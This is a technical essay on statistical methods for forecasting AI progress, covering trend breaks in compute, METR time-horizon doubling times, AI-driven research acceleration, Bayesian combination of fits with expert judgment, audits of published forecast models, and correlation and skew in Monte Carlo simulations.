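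To estimate when the trend will break, suppose that the largest training run costs $1 billion today and compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year. Budgets then have to grow by about 0.43 OOM a year. If the most that any developer will pay is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 billion and $1 trillion on a log scale, the break comes between 2.3 and 7 years from now. This range spans less than five years, despite the hundredfold uncertainty about the ceiling, because budgets grow so quickly. A constant 10% annual risk of a break would instead leave a 48% chance that growth is still fast after seven years. The ceiling model can still be wrong if the ceiling moves, for example because AI revenue grows.

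*Physical limits.* Hobbhahn and Besiroglu applied similar reasoning to chips in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the improvement in performance. They extended both trends but stopped each at a limit. They set these limits by drawing, in each of 1,000 runs, a minimum transistor size, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and a minimum number of transistors per core.

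Every simulated path therefore bends twice, at median dates of 2030 and 2033, and then stays flat. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that curves fit the historical data no better than straight lines, so the slowdown comes entirely from the physical argument.

The forecast covers only 32-bit arithmetic and excludes tensor cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training today. It also leaves out three-dimensional chip designs and entirely new kinds of hardware. AI chips could therefore keep improving in other ways even if the limit holds as predicted. A forecaster who uses a physical limit should give some probability to engineers finding a way around it.

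*From compute to capability.* *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates what a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress twice. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then in the long run

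growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is constant. With researchers included as a separate input whose growth doesn't slow, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The three researchers estimated c from OpenAI's history and took future compute from press reports of OpenAI's spending forecasts. Under those forecasts, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% time horizon reaches it seven years later than on the old trend. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower pace.

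Whitfill and his co-authors tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the returns to compute seemed to fall slightly for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven, and two model families are too few to show which estimate is better.

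The model also assumes that compute and time horizons grow at a steady ratio. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that growth in time horizons sped up to roughly 10x a year in 2024 and 2025 without a matching rise in compute growth. If the speed-up ends, as the post predicts, the old ratio may return, but if it reflects a lasting improvement in research methods, the projected delays are probably too long.

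In an input distribution, the 2033 date should apply only to runs in which compute slows as assumed. The forecaster also has to give that slowdown a probability and vary c.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The delay also assumes that AI doesn't take over enough research to make up for scarce compute. If it did, the trend could break upwards. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips:

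(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

They estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual effect since coding agents appeared at roughly 9% and think it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In a METR research note from July 2026, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

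The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that AI does not yet meet the condition. A forecaster who thinks the ratio of the two figures could easily be off by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a log scale) would put the chance that AI already meets it at 23%.

Progress can also speed up without meeting the condition. At 9%, the feedback has 60% of the strength required to sustain itself. If the other inputs keep growing steadily and the elasticities stay constant, the same equations imply that algorithmic progress would eventually settle at no less than 2.5 times the pace it would have without AI's help. Some of that effect is already in recent data, so adding all of it to the fitted trend would count that part twice.

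Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Two figures support a strong effect. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic figures showing that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure how much developers use AI, which could rise much faster than research output.

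A METR experiment provides evidence against it. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimized heavily. The Decoder reports that the six models made only small contributions. This tests research ability more directly, but it covers one narrow problem on which people had already made the easy improvements.

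Theorists disagree about how far an acceleration could go. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Toby Ord argues that such models make this outcome look too easy. In his analysis, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. This is a demanding requirement because training runs and experiments take time. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the requirement isn't met.

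An acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others. If AI can improve only the part that uses half the compute, even unlimited progress there would just double overall efficiency. That is 0.3 OOM, or about six months of growth in the switching example. The simulation therefore needs a probability that a fast regime ends, as well as a probability that it begins.

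Adding an acceleration to the switching example changes the distribution much more than it changes the average. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a permanent drop to 0.2 OOM a year and a 10% chance of a permanent rise to 1.0, with no further switches. Expected growth over ten years is 6 OOM, the same as if the current trend continued. But only 11% of runs stay on that trend for all ten years, and the standard deviation is 2.9 OOM.

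## Combining the fitted estimate with judgment

In the switching example, a regression could supply the current growth rate of 0.6 OOM a year, but someone had to guess the 10% yearly chance of a slowdown. Most AI forecasts combine estimates and guesses like this. The same estimate and the same guess can give quite different input distributions, depending on how they are combined.

### Four methods and what they assume

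A Bayesian forecaster starts with a *prior*, a distribution for the growth rate that doesn't depend on the fitted data, and updates it. If the prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, the fit has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and both are normal, the result has

mean = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

variance = 1 / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

The method weights the prior and the fitted estimate in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. It assumes that the two are independent evidence about the same number, so the combined estimate is more certain than either one.

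A *weighted pool* combines the fit with a distribution elicited from people. A linear pool is a mixture like the one for time windows. It suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two sources is right but doesn't know which. A logarithmic pool of normal distributions multiplies each source's precision by its weight before combining the sources. If the weights add up to one, the result can't be more certain than the more precise source.

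A *judged multiplier* scales the fitted rate up or down. In METR's fit since 2023, the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the logarithm of the multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two are independent, their variances add, and the multiplier accounts for 90% of the total. Independence fails if the forecaster picks the multiplier to reach a rate they already had in mind, because a faster fit would have led them to pick a smaller multiplier.

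Finally, the forecaster can run the model and then adjust its output. The adjustment can account for errors in the model's structure that no input represents, but it doesn't show which input was wrong, so nobody can reuse the correction in another model. The forecaster also has to avoid correcting for the same problem twice. Eli Lifland has said he accounts for the difficulty of creating long tasks partly through his model's doubling difficulty growth factor and partly through his final adjustment. This is legitimate if each covers only part of the problem, but readers can't easily check the split.

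### A prior for the time horizon

METR's doubling time of 131 days equals 2.79 doublings a year, and its interval implies a standard deviation of 0.29. Suppose a forecaster's prior is 1.86 doublings a year, or one every 196 days, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The formulas give a combined estimate of 2.68 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.27. The prior gets only 12% of the weight, so the forecaster's judgment lowers the estimate by only 0.11 doublings a year.

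This calculation assumes the future rate will equal the past rate. If the prior is about the future rate, the fit is evidence about it only to the extent that the rate stays the same. The forecaster can give the possible change a standard deviation, say 0.6, and add its variance to the fit's, which raises the fit's variance from 0.084 to 0.444. Repeating the calculation then gives 2.41 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.51.

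| Standard deviation of drift | Weight on the prior | Doublings a year | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.68 | 136 days | 114–170 days |
| 0.3 | 21% | 2.59 | 141 days | 110–196 days |
| 0.6 | 41% | 2.41 | 152 days | 107–260 days |
| 1.0 | 63% | 2.21 | 166 days | 106–380 days |

More drift makes slow growth much more plausible but barely moves the fast end of the range, because the distribution shifts towards the slower prior as it widens. If the prior were about the past rate instead, the forecaster should combine it with the fitted estimate first and then add the drift. With a drift of 0.6, that gives 2.68 doublings a year, with doubling times ranging from 92 to 263 days.

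The 0.6 standard deviation for drift is a judgment, and past trend breaks suggest that it is fairly small. The 2018 slowdown in frontier compute multiplied the slope by about 0.7. The same proportional change here would lower the rate by 0.84 doublings a year, or 1.4 standard deviations of drift. The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplied the slope by 1.9, which here would be a change of more than four standard deviations.

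The combined distribution also assigns a probability below 0.1% to a doubling time of 89 days or less, although METR measured 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster who takes the recent fit seriously should therefore mix the fits from different time windows before applying the prior, or use distributions with heavier tails.

An equal linear pool of the original fit and the prior has a median of 144 days, close to the Bayesian answers, but its 95% range runs from 108 to about 670 days. Half the runs draw from the prior and use none of the data, which makes sense only if the forecaster thinks the prior is as likely as the fit to be the better guide.

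### An audit of the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model of transformative AI is now mainly of historical interest, but its inputs show how to combine a poll with a fitted trend. In each run, the model multiplies a rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision by a "domain transfer multiplier", which represents how much faster or slower progress would be in potentially transformative models than in vision. Epoch AI got the multiplier from an internal poll, which gave a median of 0.66 and an 80% interval of 0.35 to 1.24, so most of the probability is on slower progress.

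The model's description gives the vision rate as 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. But the appendix, which specifies the simulation, uses a normal distribution with a mean of 0.550 and a standard deviation of 0.156. That implies an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, the range from the earlier staff poll that Epoch said it had replaced in July 2023. The appendix also implies spending growth of 34% to 91% a year, a range that Epoch dropped in October 2023.

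The new range for spending growth is confusing too. Epoch writes that spending will increase by 146% to 246% a year, but it puts historical growth between 25.9% and 151.3%. Epoch probably means that each year's spending will be 1.46 to 2.46 times the previous year's.

These differences matter to anyone who rebuilds the model. With the multiplier at its median, algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.37 OOM a year at the appendix's rate and 0.27 OOM at the description's rate. By 2030 the gap is 0.8 OOM, a factor of about six. The outdated spending range has the opposite effect, so the two errors partly cancel.

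The poll also contributes more uncertainty than the trend does. The multiplier accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the algorithmic rate with the appendix's figures, and just over half with the wider vision interval. Ho and colleagues' later rate for language models gives a rough check on the poll. It is about 1.08 times the vision rate, which is near the 84th percentile of the polled distribution. If language models are the right comparison, the poll's median was too low, but the miss is not serious.

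Another poll set the ceiling on algorithmic progress, with a median of 5.2 OOM above the 2023 level and an 80% interval of about 2.2 to 12. The model applies the ceiling with the formula

κ(v, l) = l(1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is the gain without a limit and l is the limit. When v reaches l, the formula still gives 63% of the limit, only 0.2 OOM less. Growth therefore continues at nearly full speed and then stops almost at once, around 2036 if every algorithmic input is at its median. The polled ceiling has little effect on the median path to 2030 but a large one on later decades.

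A third poll supplied the gains from specialized hardware, which Epoch meant to cap at a factor of 250. The printed formula takes the larger of the projected gain and the cap instead of the smaller, so every run would get the full 250-fold gain immediately. Two more polls help set the computing requirement. In one, respondents estimated how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell an AI's writing from an expert's. The 15th and 85th percentile answers were 9.84 and 290 times as much, and Epoch calls this input perhaps the most subjective of all.

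### How the AI Futures authors set the doubling time

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses the present doubling time of the time horizon as an input. The project set this input by judgment, taking METR's fits into account, with a median of 5.5 months (about 167 days). Lifland explained that this was slower than the recent trend might suggest, to allow for the possibility that the acceleration was temporary.

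In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, lowered his median to 4 months, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons: METR's revised suite showed a faster trend, newly measured models continued the fast trend since 2024, and the authors further analysed the doubling time implied by older data. The new medians are about 122 and 137 days, on either side of METR's 131-day fit and well above its 89-day fit.

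Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. (This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) The doubling time was one cause. Another was that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

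Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjust the model's output separately. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032. The AI Futures Project reports that his main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the distribution in both directions.

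By August 2026, the forecast included two additional ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecast is a weighted mixture of these and the time-horizon method, with the most weight on uplift.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months and give a date in spring 2028.

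Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time is longer than the data he cited suggests. In Anthropic's employee surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. The authors raised this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo raised it again, partly because he deferred to two researchers who thought growth was slower. His caution seems justified because the surveys are hard to compare. AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second is a geometric mean.

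Each author again made a final adjustment. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. He also moved his forecast one month earlier because AI progress seemed to be at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which pointed to an automated coder in mid-2027. Lifland lengthened his forecast for the same reasons as before. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that month, thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

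### Reweighting whole simulations

In November 2026 the authors changed their forecasts again, after METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's fitted estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

METR then widened that range by judgment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, which is about a third wider than the fitted interval on a log scale. Its reasons included that the index covers easily checked tasks and that its baseline growth rate may have been unusually slow. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in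 October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by keeping the existing input distributions and discarding simulated runs that didn't match the new estimate. This filtering is a Bayesian update that changes all the inputs at once while preserving the relationships between them. In the filtered model, the median arrival date of a *superhuman AI researcher*, which could replace a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 made the date later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less steeply.

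The authors got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 with simpler extrapolations, and they all now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

Filtering works well when many runs match the observation. If fewer than 4% do, the result depends on the tails of the input distributions, which the forecasters had set largely by judgment and had little reason to examine closely. An observation that surprising is also evidence that the model's structure is wrong, which filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no strong conclusions. Runs with a speed-up well below 1.7x should also keep some weight, because METR's range is 1.3x to 3x.

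Economists have used a gentler version of this method for long-run growth. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, fitted a Bayesian model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Even with that much data, their 100-year growth paths were very uncertain. Rennert and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, needed paths to 2300, so they asked growth economists for probability distributions of future income in rich countries and reweighted the model's simulated paths to match their answers.

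The economists' survey answers largely determine the projected growth of rich countries, while the model supplies what they weren't asked about, such as how each country's income moves with the others'. Someone forecasting AI progress could similarly ask experts to estimate training compute in 2030 and 2035, then reweight simulated paths to match their answers. But if those answers fall far outside the simulated range, a few extreme paths will get nearly all the weight.

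### Experts who have already seen the trend

The Bayesian formulas assume that the prior contains none of the information in the fit. That is hard to achieve with AI trends, because nearly everyone qualified to give a prior has seen METR's chart. The example's prior of 1.86 doublings a year happens to equal METR's rate for the full series, which includes every model since 2023. A forecaster who based the prior on that rate would count the recent models twice.

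Suppose an expert has done the calculation with a drift of 0.6 and reports 2.41 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.51. If the forecaster treats this as a prior and updates it with the same fit, the result is 2.55 with a standard deviation of 0.41. The 95% range for the doubling time shrinks from 107–260 days to 109–208 days, although no new data has been added.

Prediction markets have the same problem. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a distribution with a median of about 3.9 months. They were predicting METR's fitted trend at the end of the year and could look up the fits it had already published. Their distribution may be a good replacement for the fit, but it isn't independent evidence to combine with it.

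Asking more experts doesn't help much if they rely on the same data. Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. For a similar reason, the agreement between the AI Futures Project's three methods in August is weak evidence. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. They acknowledge they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

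Lifland used a stronger safeguard for the time horizon curve. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he explains that he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in time horizon would be relative to each other, without knowing what value these judgments implied for the model's parameter. He then chose the value that matched them most closely. This makes it harder to steer the forecast towards a preferred date, although it can't remove the influence of what he already knew about the data.

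If the experts have seen the fit, the cleanest solution is to use their distribution as the final answer. Another option is to ask them only about things the fit can't include, such as the chance that investment falls or that a new training method changes the rate. A logarithmic pool is a compromise, because its weights limit how much certainty the forecaster gains from overlapping sources. With equal weights in the first example, the pool has the same centre as the Bayesian answer, 2.68, but a standard deviation of 0.39 instead of 0.27.

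### Whether judgment improves on extrapolation

One of the few direct comparisons of expert judgment with fitted trends comes from energy technology. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked past cost forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys of experts, and the researchers generated the others from cost trends over time or with deployment.

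The models did better overall. Their medians were closer to the actual costs, and their 90% ranges contained those costs much more often. Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so expert judgment may not supply the uncertainty missing from a fit.

Recent AI forecasts have often underestimated progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but by April the measured time horizons were still on the fast trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two successive rounds of models that beat its author's expectations. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.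 These misses all come from one period of fast progress, so they are closer to one error than to several and less damning than they look.

Judgment can help because a fit can't account for causes that haven't yet affected the data. A trend fitted before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration at Anthropic. Judgment can also protect against errors in a model. Lifland's 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model had mistakes he hadn't found. It did have some, and in December 2025 he was glad he had made the adjustment.

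That example has since become less convincing. Lifland now expects a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. If he is right, the flawed model's date was closer than his adjusted one. Others think the authors have overcorrected. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50%.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project think that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, yet they keep adjusting their model's output. This is consistent if the adjustments are for specific things the model leaves out. There is less evidence for shifting the median because a fast trend feels unsustainable. Judgment is probably more useful for setting the drift in the Bayesian example, since the data barely constrain it and it is almost certainly not zero. Forecasters should publish the unadjusted distribution next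 to the adjusted one, so that readers can later check whether the adjustment helped.

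## Running the simulation without losing or inventing uncertainty

A simulation with good input distributions can still produce the wrong spread, because the spread also depends on how the simulation draws values from them. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.1 OOM a year, with 0.7 from training compute and 0.4 from algorithms, and the two rates have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15 OOM a year. If the rates are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.18 OOM a year.

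### One rate for the whole run

If growth is constant but the forecaster doesn't know the rate, each run should draw one rate and use it for every year. If the rate has a standard deviation of 0.18 OOM per year, growth over ten years then has a standard deviation of 1.8 OOM, because a run that draws a rate 0.18 above the mean stays 0.18 above it every year.

If the simulation draws a new rate every year, high and low years mostly cancel, and the standard deviation after ten years is only 0.18 × √10, or 0.57 OOM. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet, where a random-number formula draws a new value in every row. Average growth is 11 OOM either way, so checking the central forecast won't reveal the mistake.

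Growth also varies from year to year in reality, and a simulation can include both kinds of uncertainty. If the constant rate has a standard deviation of σ and the yearly variation has a standard deviation of ν, the variance of growth over T years is

T²σ² + Tν²

With σ = 0.18 and ν = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.35 OOM after one year and 2.03 after ten. Without the yearly variation, it would be 0.18 and 1.8. The yearly variation therefore matters most in forecasts shorter than about three years. The formula assumes that shocks persist, as in a random walk. If they fade quickly, the forecaster should add noise once, at the forecast date.

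If the rate lasts several years before changing, the result falls in between. Drawing a new rate every five years gives a ten-year standard deviation of 1.27 OOM.

### Correlation between compute and algorithms

If compute growth and algorithmic growth have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is

σ²(compute) + σ²(algorithms) + 2ρ σ(compute) σ(algorithms)

| Correlation | Standard deviation of ten-year growth (OOM) | 95% range of ten-year growth (OOM) |
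|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 8.4–13.6 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 7.5–14.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 6.7–15.3 |

The median is 11 OOM in every row. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2024) describes the same pattern in project cost estimates, where a wrong correlation generally causes larger errors further from the median.

It isn't obvious whether the correlation should be positive or negative. The case for a negative one comes from how researchers estimate algorithmic progress. They often measure total progress and subtract the part due to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does this with the formula

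g(algorithms) = g(time horizon)/ε − g(compute)

where each g is a growth rate in natural logarithms, and ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If the researchers overestimate compute growth by 0.1, they underestimate algorithmic growth by 0.1, and the sum of the two rates stays the same.

Suppose the example's algorithmic rate came from this formula, and the errors in the first term and in compute growth were independent. The correlation between the two rates would then be −0.10/0.15 = −0.67, and the standard deviation of ten-year growth would be 1.12 OOM. Drawing the two rates independently would overstate that standard deviation by about 60%.

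Errors in ε have a different effect because the formula divides by ε, so underestimating ε raises the result more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x. This asymmetry at least partly explains why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

A model that uses both the return to compute and the rate of algorithmic progress should draw them as a pair. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Llama 2 estimate of algorithmic progress, 4x a year, goes with a return to compute, k, of 0.20, and the Llama 3.1 estimate, 20x a year, goes with a k of 0.12. The method attributes more progress to algorithms when compute explains less. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, these pairs imply that frontier capability rises by 0.58 and 0.54 points a year on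 the paper's scale, both close to the measured 0.55. Swapping the values of k gives 0.90 and 0.35, both outside the paper's 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Independent draws would therefore include many combinations that contradict the data they were estimated from.

The argument for a positive correlation concerns future growth, where a rise in investment pays for both larger training runs and more research. In Whitfill and his co-authors' model, algorithmic growth eventually becomes proportional to growth in experiment compute, and they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for the ratio. If experiment compute grows at the same rate as training compute, the correlation in the example is 0.63. If research also depends on staff, and staff numbers grow independently of compute, their figures imply a ratio of about 0.31 and a correlation of 0.21.

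Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found evidence for a weaker link. He catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their developers needed. Half would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than the training of GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But this count doesn't weight the innovations by their benefits.

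*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most past efficiency gains appear mainly in large models. This may be true even of innovations that take few resources to develop. If so, slower compute growth would reduce the measured gains even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. With compute growth halved from 0.7 to 0.35 OOM a year, effective compute would take 8 years to grow by 6 OOM if algorithmic progress continued at 0.4 OOM a year, but 10.9 years if it halved too.

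These arguments are compatible, because the negative correlation is between errors in past rates and the positive one is between future changes in those rates. A simulation can draw the past rates together, for example from the same bootstrap resample, then add positively correlated future changes. If past errors and future changes each contribute half the variance of compute growth in the example, a correlation of −0.67 between the errors would nearly cancel a correlation of 0.63 between the changes due to investment. Independent draws would then give about the right total spread, but they would be wrong for any scenario in which compute slows.

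To draw two normal rates with correlation ρ, the forecaster can take independent standard normal values z₁ and z₂ and calculate

g(compute) = 0.7 + 0.10 z₁

g(algorithms) = 0.4 + 0.15(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂)

For other distributions, Henke reviews the widely used Iman–Conover method. It reorders the draws until their ranks have the desired correlation, which leaves each input's own distribution unchanged.

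### Why arrival dates are skewed

Many forecasts estimate when effective compute will reach some requirement. If the requirement is 6 OOM away, the time to reach it is 6 divided by the growth rate. With a rate of 1.1 OOM per year and a standard deviation of 0.18, the median is about 5.5 years and the 95% range is 4.1 to 8.0 years. The range extends almost twice as far above the median as below it, although the distribution of rates is symmetric. Redrawing the rate every year would shrink the range to roughly 4.7 to 6.2 years.

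The skew gets much worse when some draws are close to zero. A rate of 0.1 OOM a year puts arrival 60 years away, and at a rate of zero or less, effective compute never reaches the requirement. Some simulations discard these draws, which makes the result look more certain.

| Standard deviation of the rate | Runs with a negative rate | 95% range, all runs | 95% range, negative rates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
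| 0.18 | almost none | 4.1–8.0 years | 4.1–8.0 years |
| 0.40 | 0.3% | 3.2–19 years | 3.2–18 years |
| 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6 years–never | 2.6–39 years |

Discarding negative rates can be justified. Algorithmic efficiency, for instance, is unlikely to fall for long, because developers can go back to older methods. But the forecaster must still decide how likely very slow growth is, and the data seldom determine this well. A log-normal distribution with a median of 1.1 and a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.5 has roughly the same spread as the last row, yet it gives a 95% range of only 2.0 to 14.5 years, because it makes rates near zero very unlikely.

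The average arrival date is unreliable even without negative rates. If the distribution of rates doesn't thin out towards zero, a few runs will give arrival dates thousands of years away, and the average won't settle however many runs you do. The median will still settle.

Assuming that an event will happen before a cutoff date also hides the tail of the distribution. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled the distribution of arrival dates in its Direct Approach model as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century. In the published results without this scaling, transformative AI arrives by 2050 in 85% of runs and by 2100 in 91%, and the 90th percentile is 2084. Of the runs in which it arrives by 2100, 93% have it arriving by 2050, so the old scaling would move the 90th percentile to before 2050.

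The distance is often uncertain as well. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. His best guess for the distance is 4 OOM of effective compute, with a plausible range of about 1 to 8. At 0.5 OOM a year, 4 OOM takes 8 years. His full simulation, which also lets AI speed up research, has a median of 2.9 years. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years, and they too leave out runs in which full automation comes after 2100.

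Davidson's distance and speed both depend on how hard full automation is. If it is easy, the distance must be short, and developers can also cross it faster because they can still devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Drawing distance and speed independently would therefore make both very short and very long transitions too rare. Ruling out large distances when full automation is easy also lowers the median distance from about 4 to 3.3 OOM and the median time from about 5 to 4 years.

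### Starting values, units and repeated trends

*Starting values.* Whitfill and his co-authors compare two paths for OpenAI's compute. One continues the fitted trend line and the other starts from the latest data point, so their levels differ between 2025 and 2027. The gap doesn't affect their time-horizon forecast, which uses only the slope. But in a forecast of when compute reaches a threshold, starting 0.3 OOM too high brings the median date forward by more than three months.

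Uncertainty about the starting level matters most when the threshold is close. With the threshold 1 OOM away, varying only the growth rate in the example gives a 95% range of 8 to 16 months, while varying only the starting level, with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, gives about 4 to 17 months.

Davidson reports instantaneous growth rates, so a quantity growing at rate g is multiplied by e^g each year. He calculates that one possible rise in research spending would make computing power per dollar grow at 85%. That is 2.34x a year, but a reader who mistook it for an ordinary annual rate would use 1.85x. Over ten years, the two results differ by a factor of about ten.

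Davidson also expects the largest training run's share of the world's chips to grow by "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". These two figures disagree, because an instantaneous rate of 72% is about 2x a year and tripling would be 110%. The 2x figure fits the rest of his calculation, in which total growth falls from about 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year once the share stops rising.

*Repeated trends.* Growth in training compute already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. A forecaster who also added Epoch AI's 0.17 OOM a year for chip performance per dollar would count that effect twice, which would raise the example's rate from 1.1 to 1.27 OOM a year and shorten the median time to arrival from 5.5 to 4.7 years. Davidson avoids this by adding the growth of spending, computing power per dollar and software, without a separate term for training compute.

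A multiplier for AI's effect on research speed should likewise cover only the speed-up that the fitted trend doesn't already include. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model forecast full coding automation later than its predecessor did, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups.

### A checklist before running the model

- Print a few runs year by year and check that each growth rate changes only when the model says it should.
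- Compare the spread after one year and after ten with a hand calculation.
- Plot the draws of related inputs against each other and look for combinations that contradict past data.
- Count the runs that never reach the threshold and publish their share.
- Convert every rate to OOM a year, and check the date and source of every starting value.
- Add up the median growth rates and compare the total with the measured growth of the combined quantity.

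## Testing the distribution against later data

A simulation can pass all these checks and still start from poor input distributions. To find out, the forecaster has to compare forecasts with outcomes. New outcomes take years to arrive, so most forecasters begin with hindcasts:

1. Write down the rules for choosing the series, the window, the curve and the weights.
2. Pick several past dates before looking at any results.
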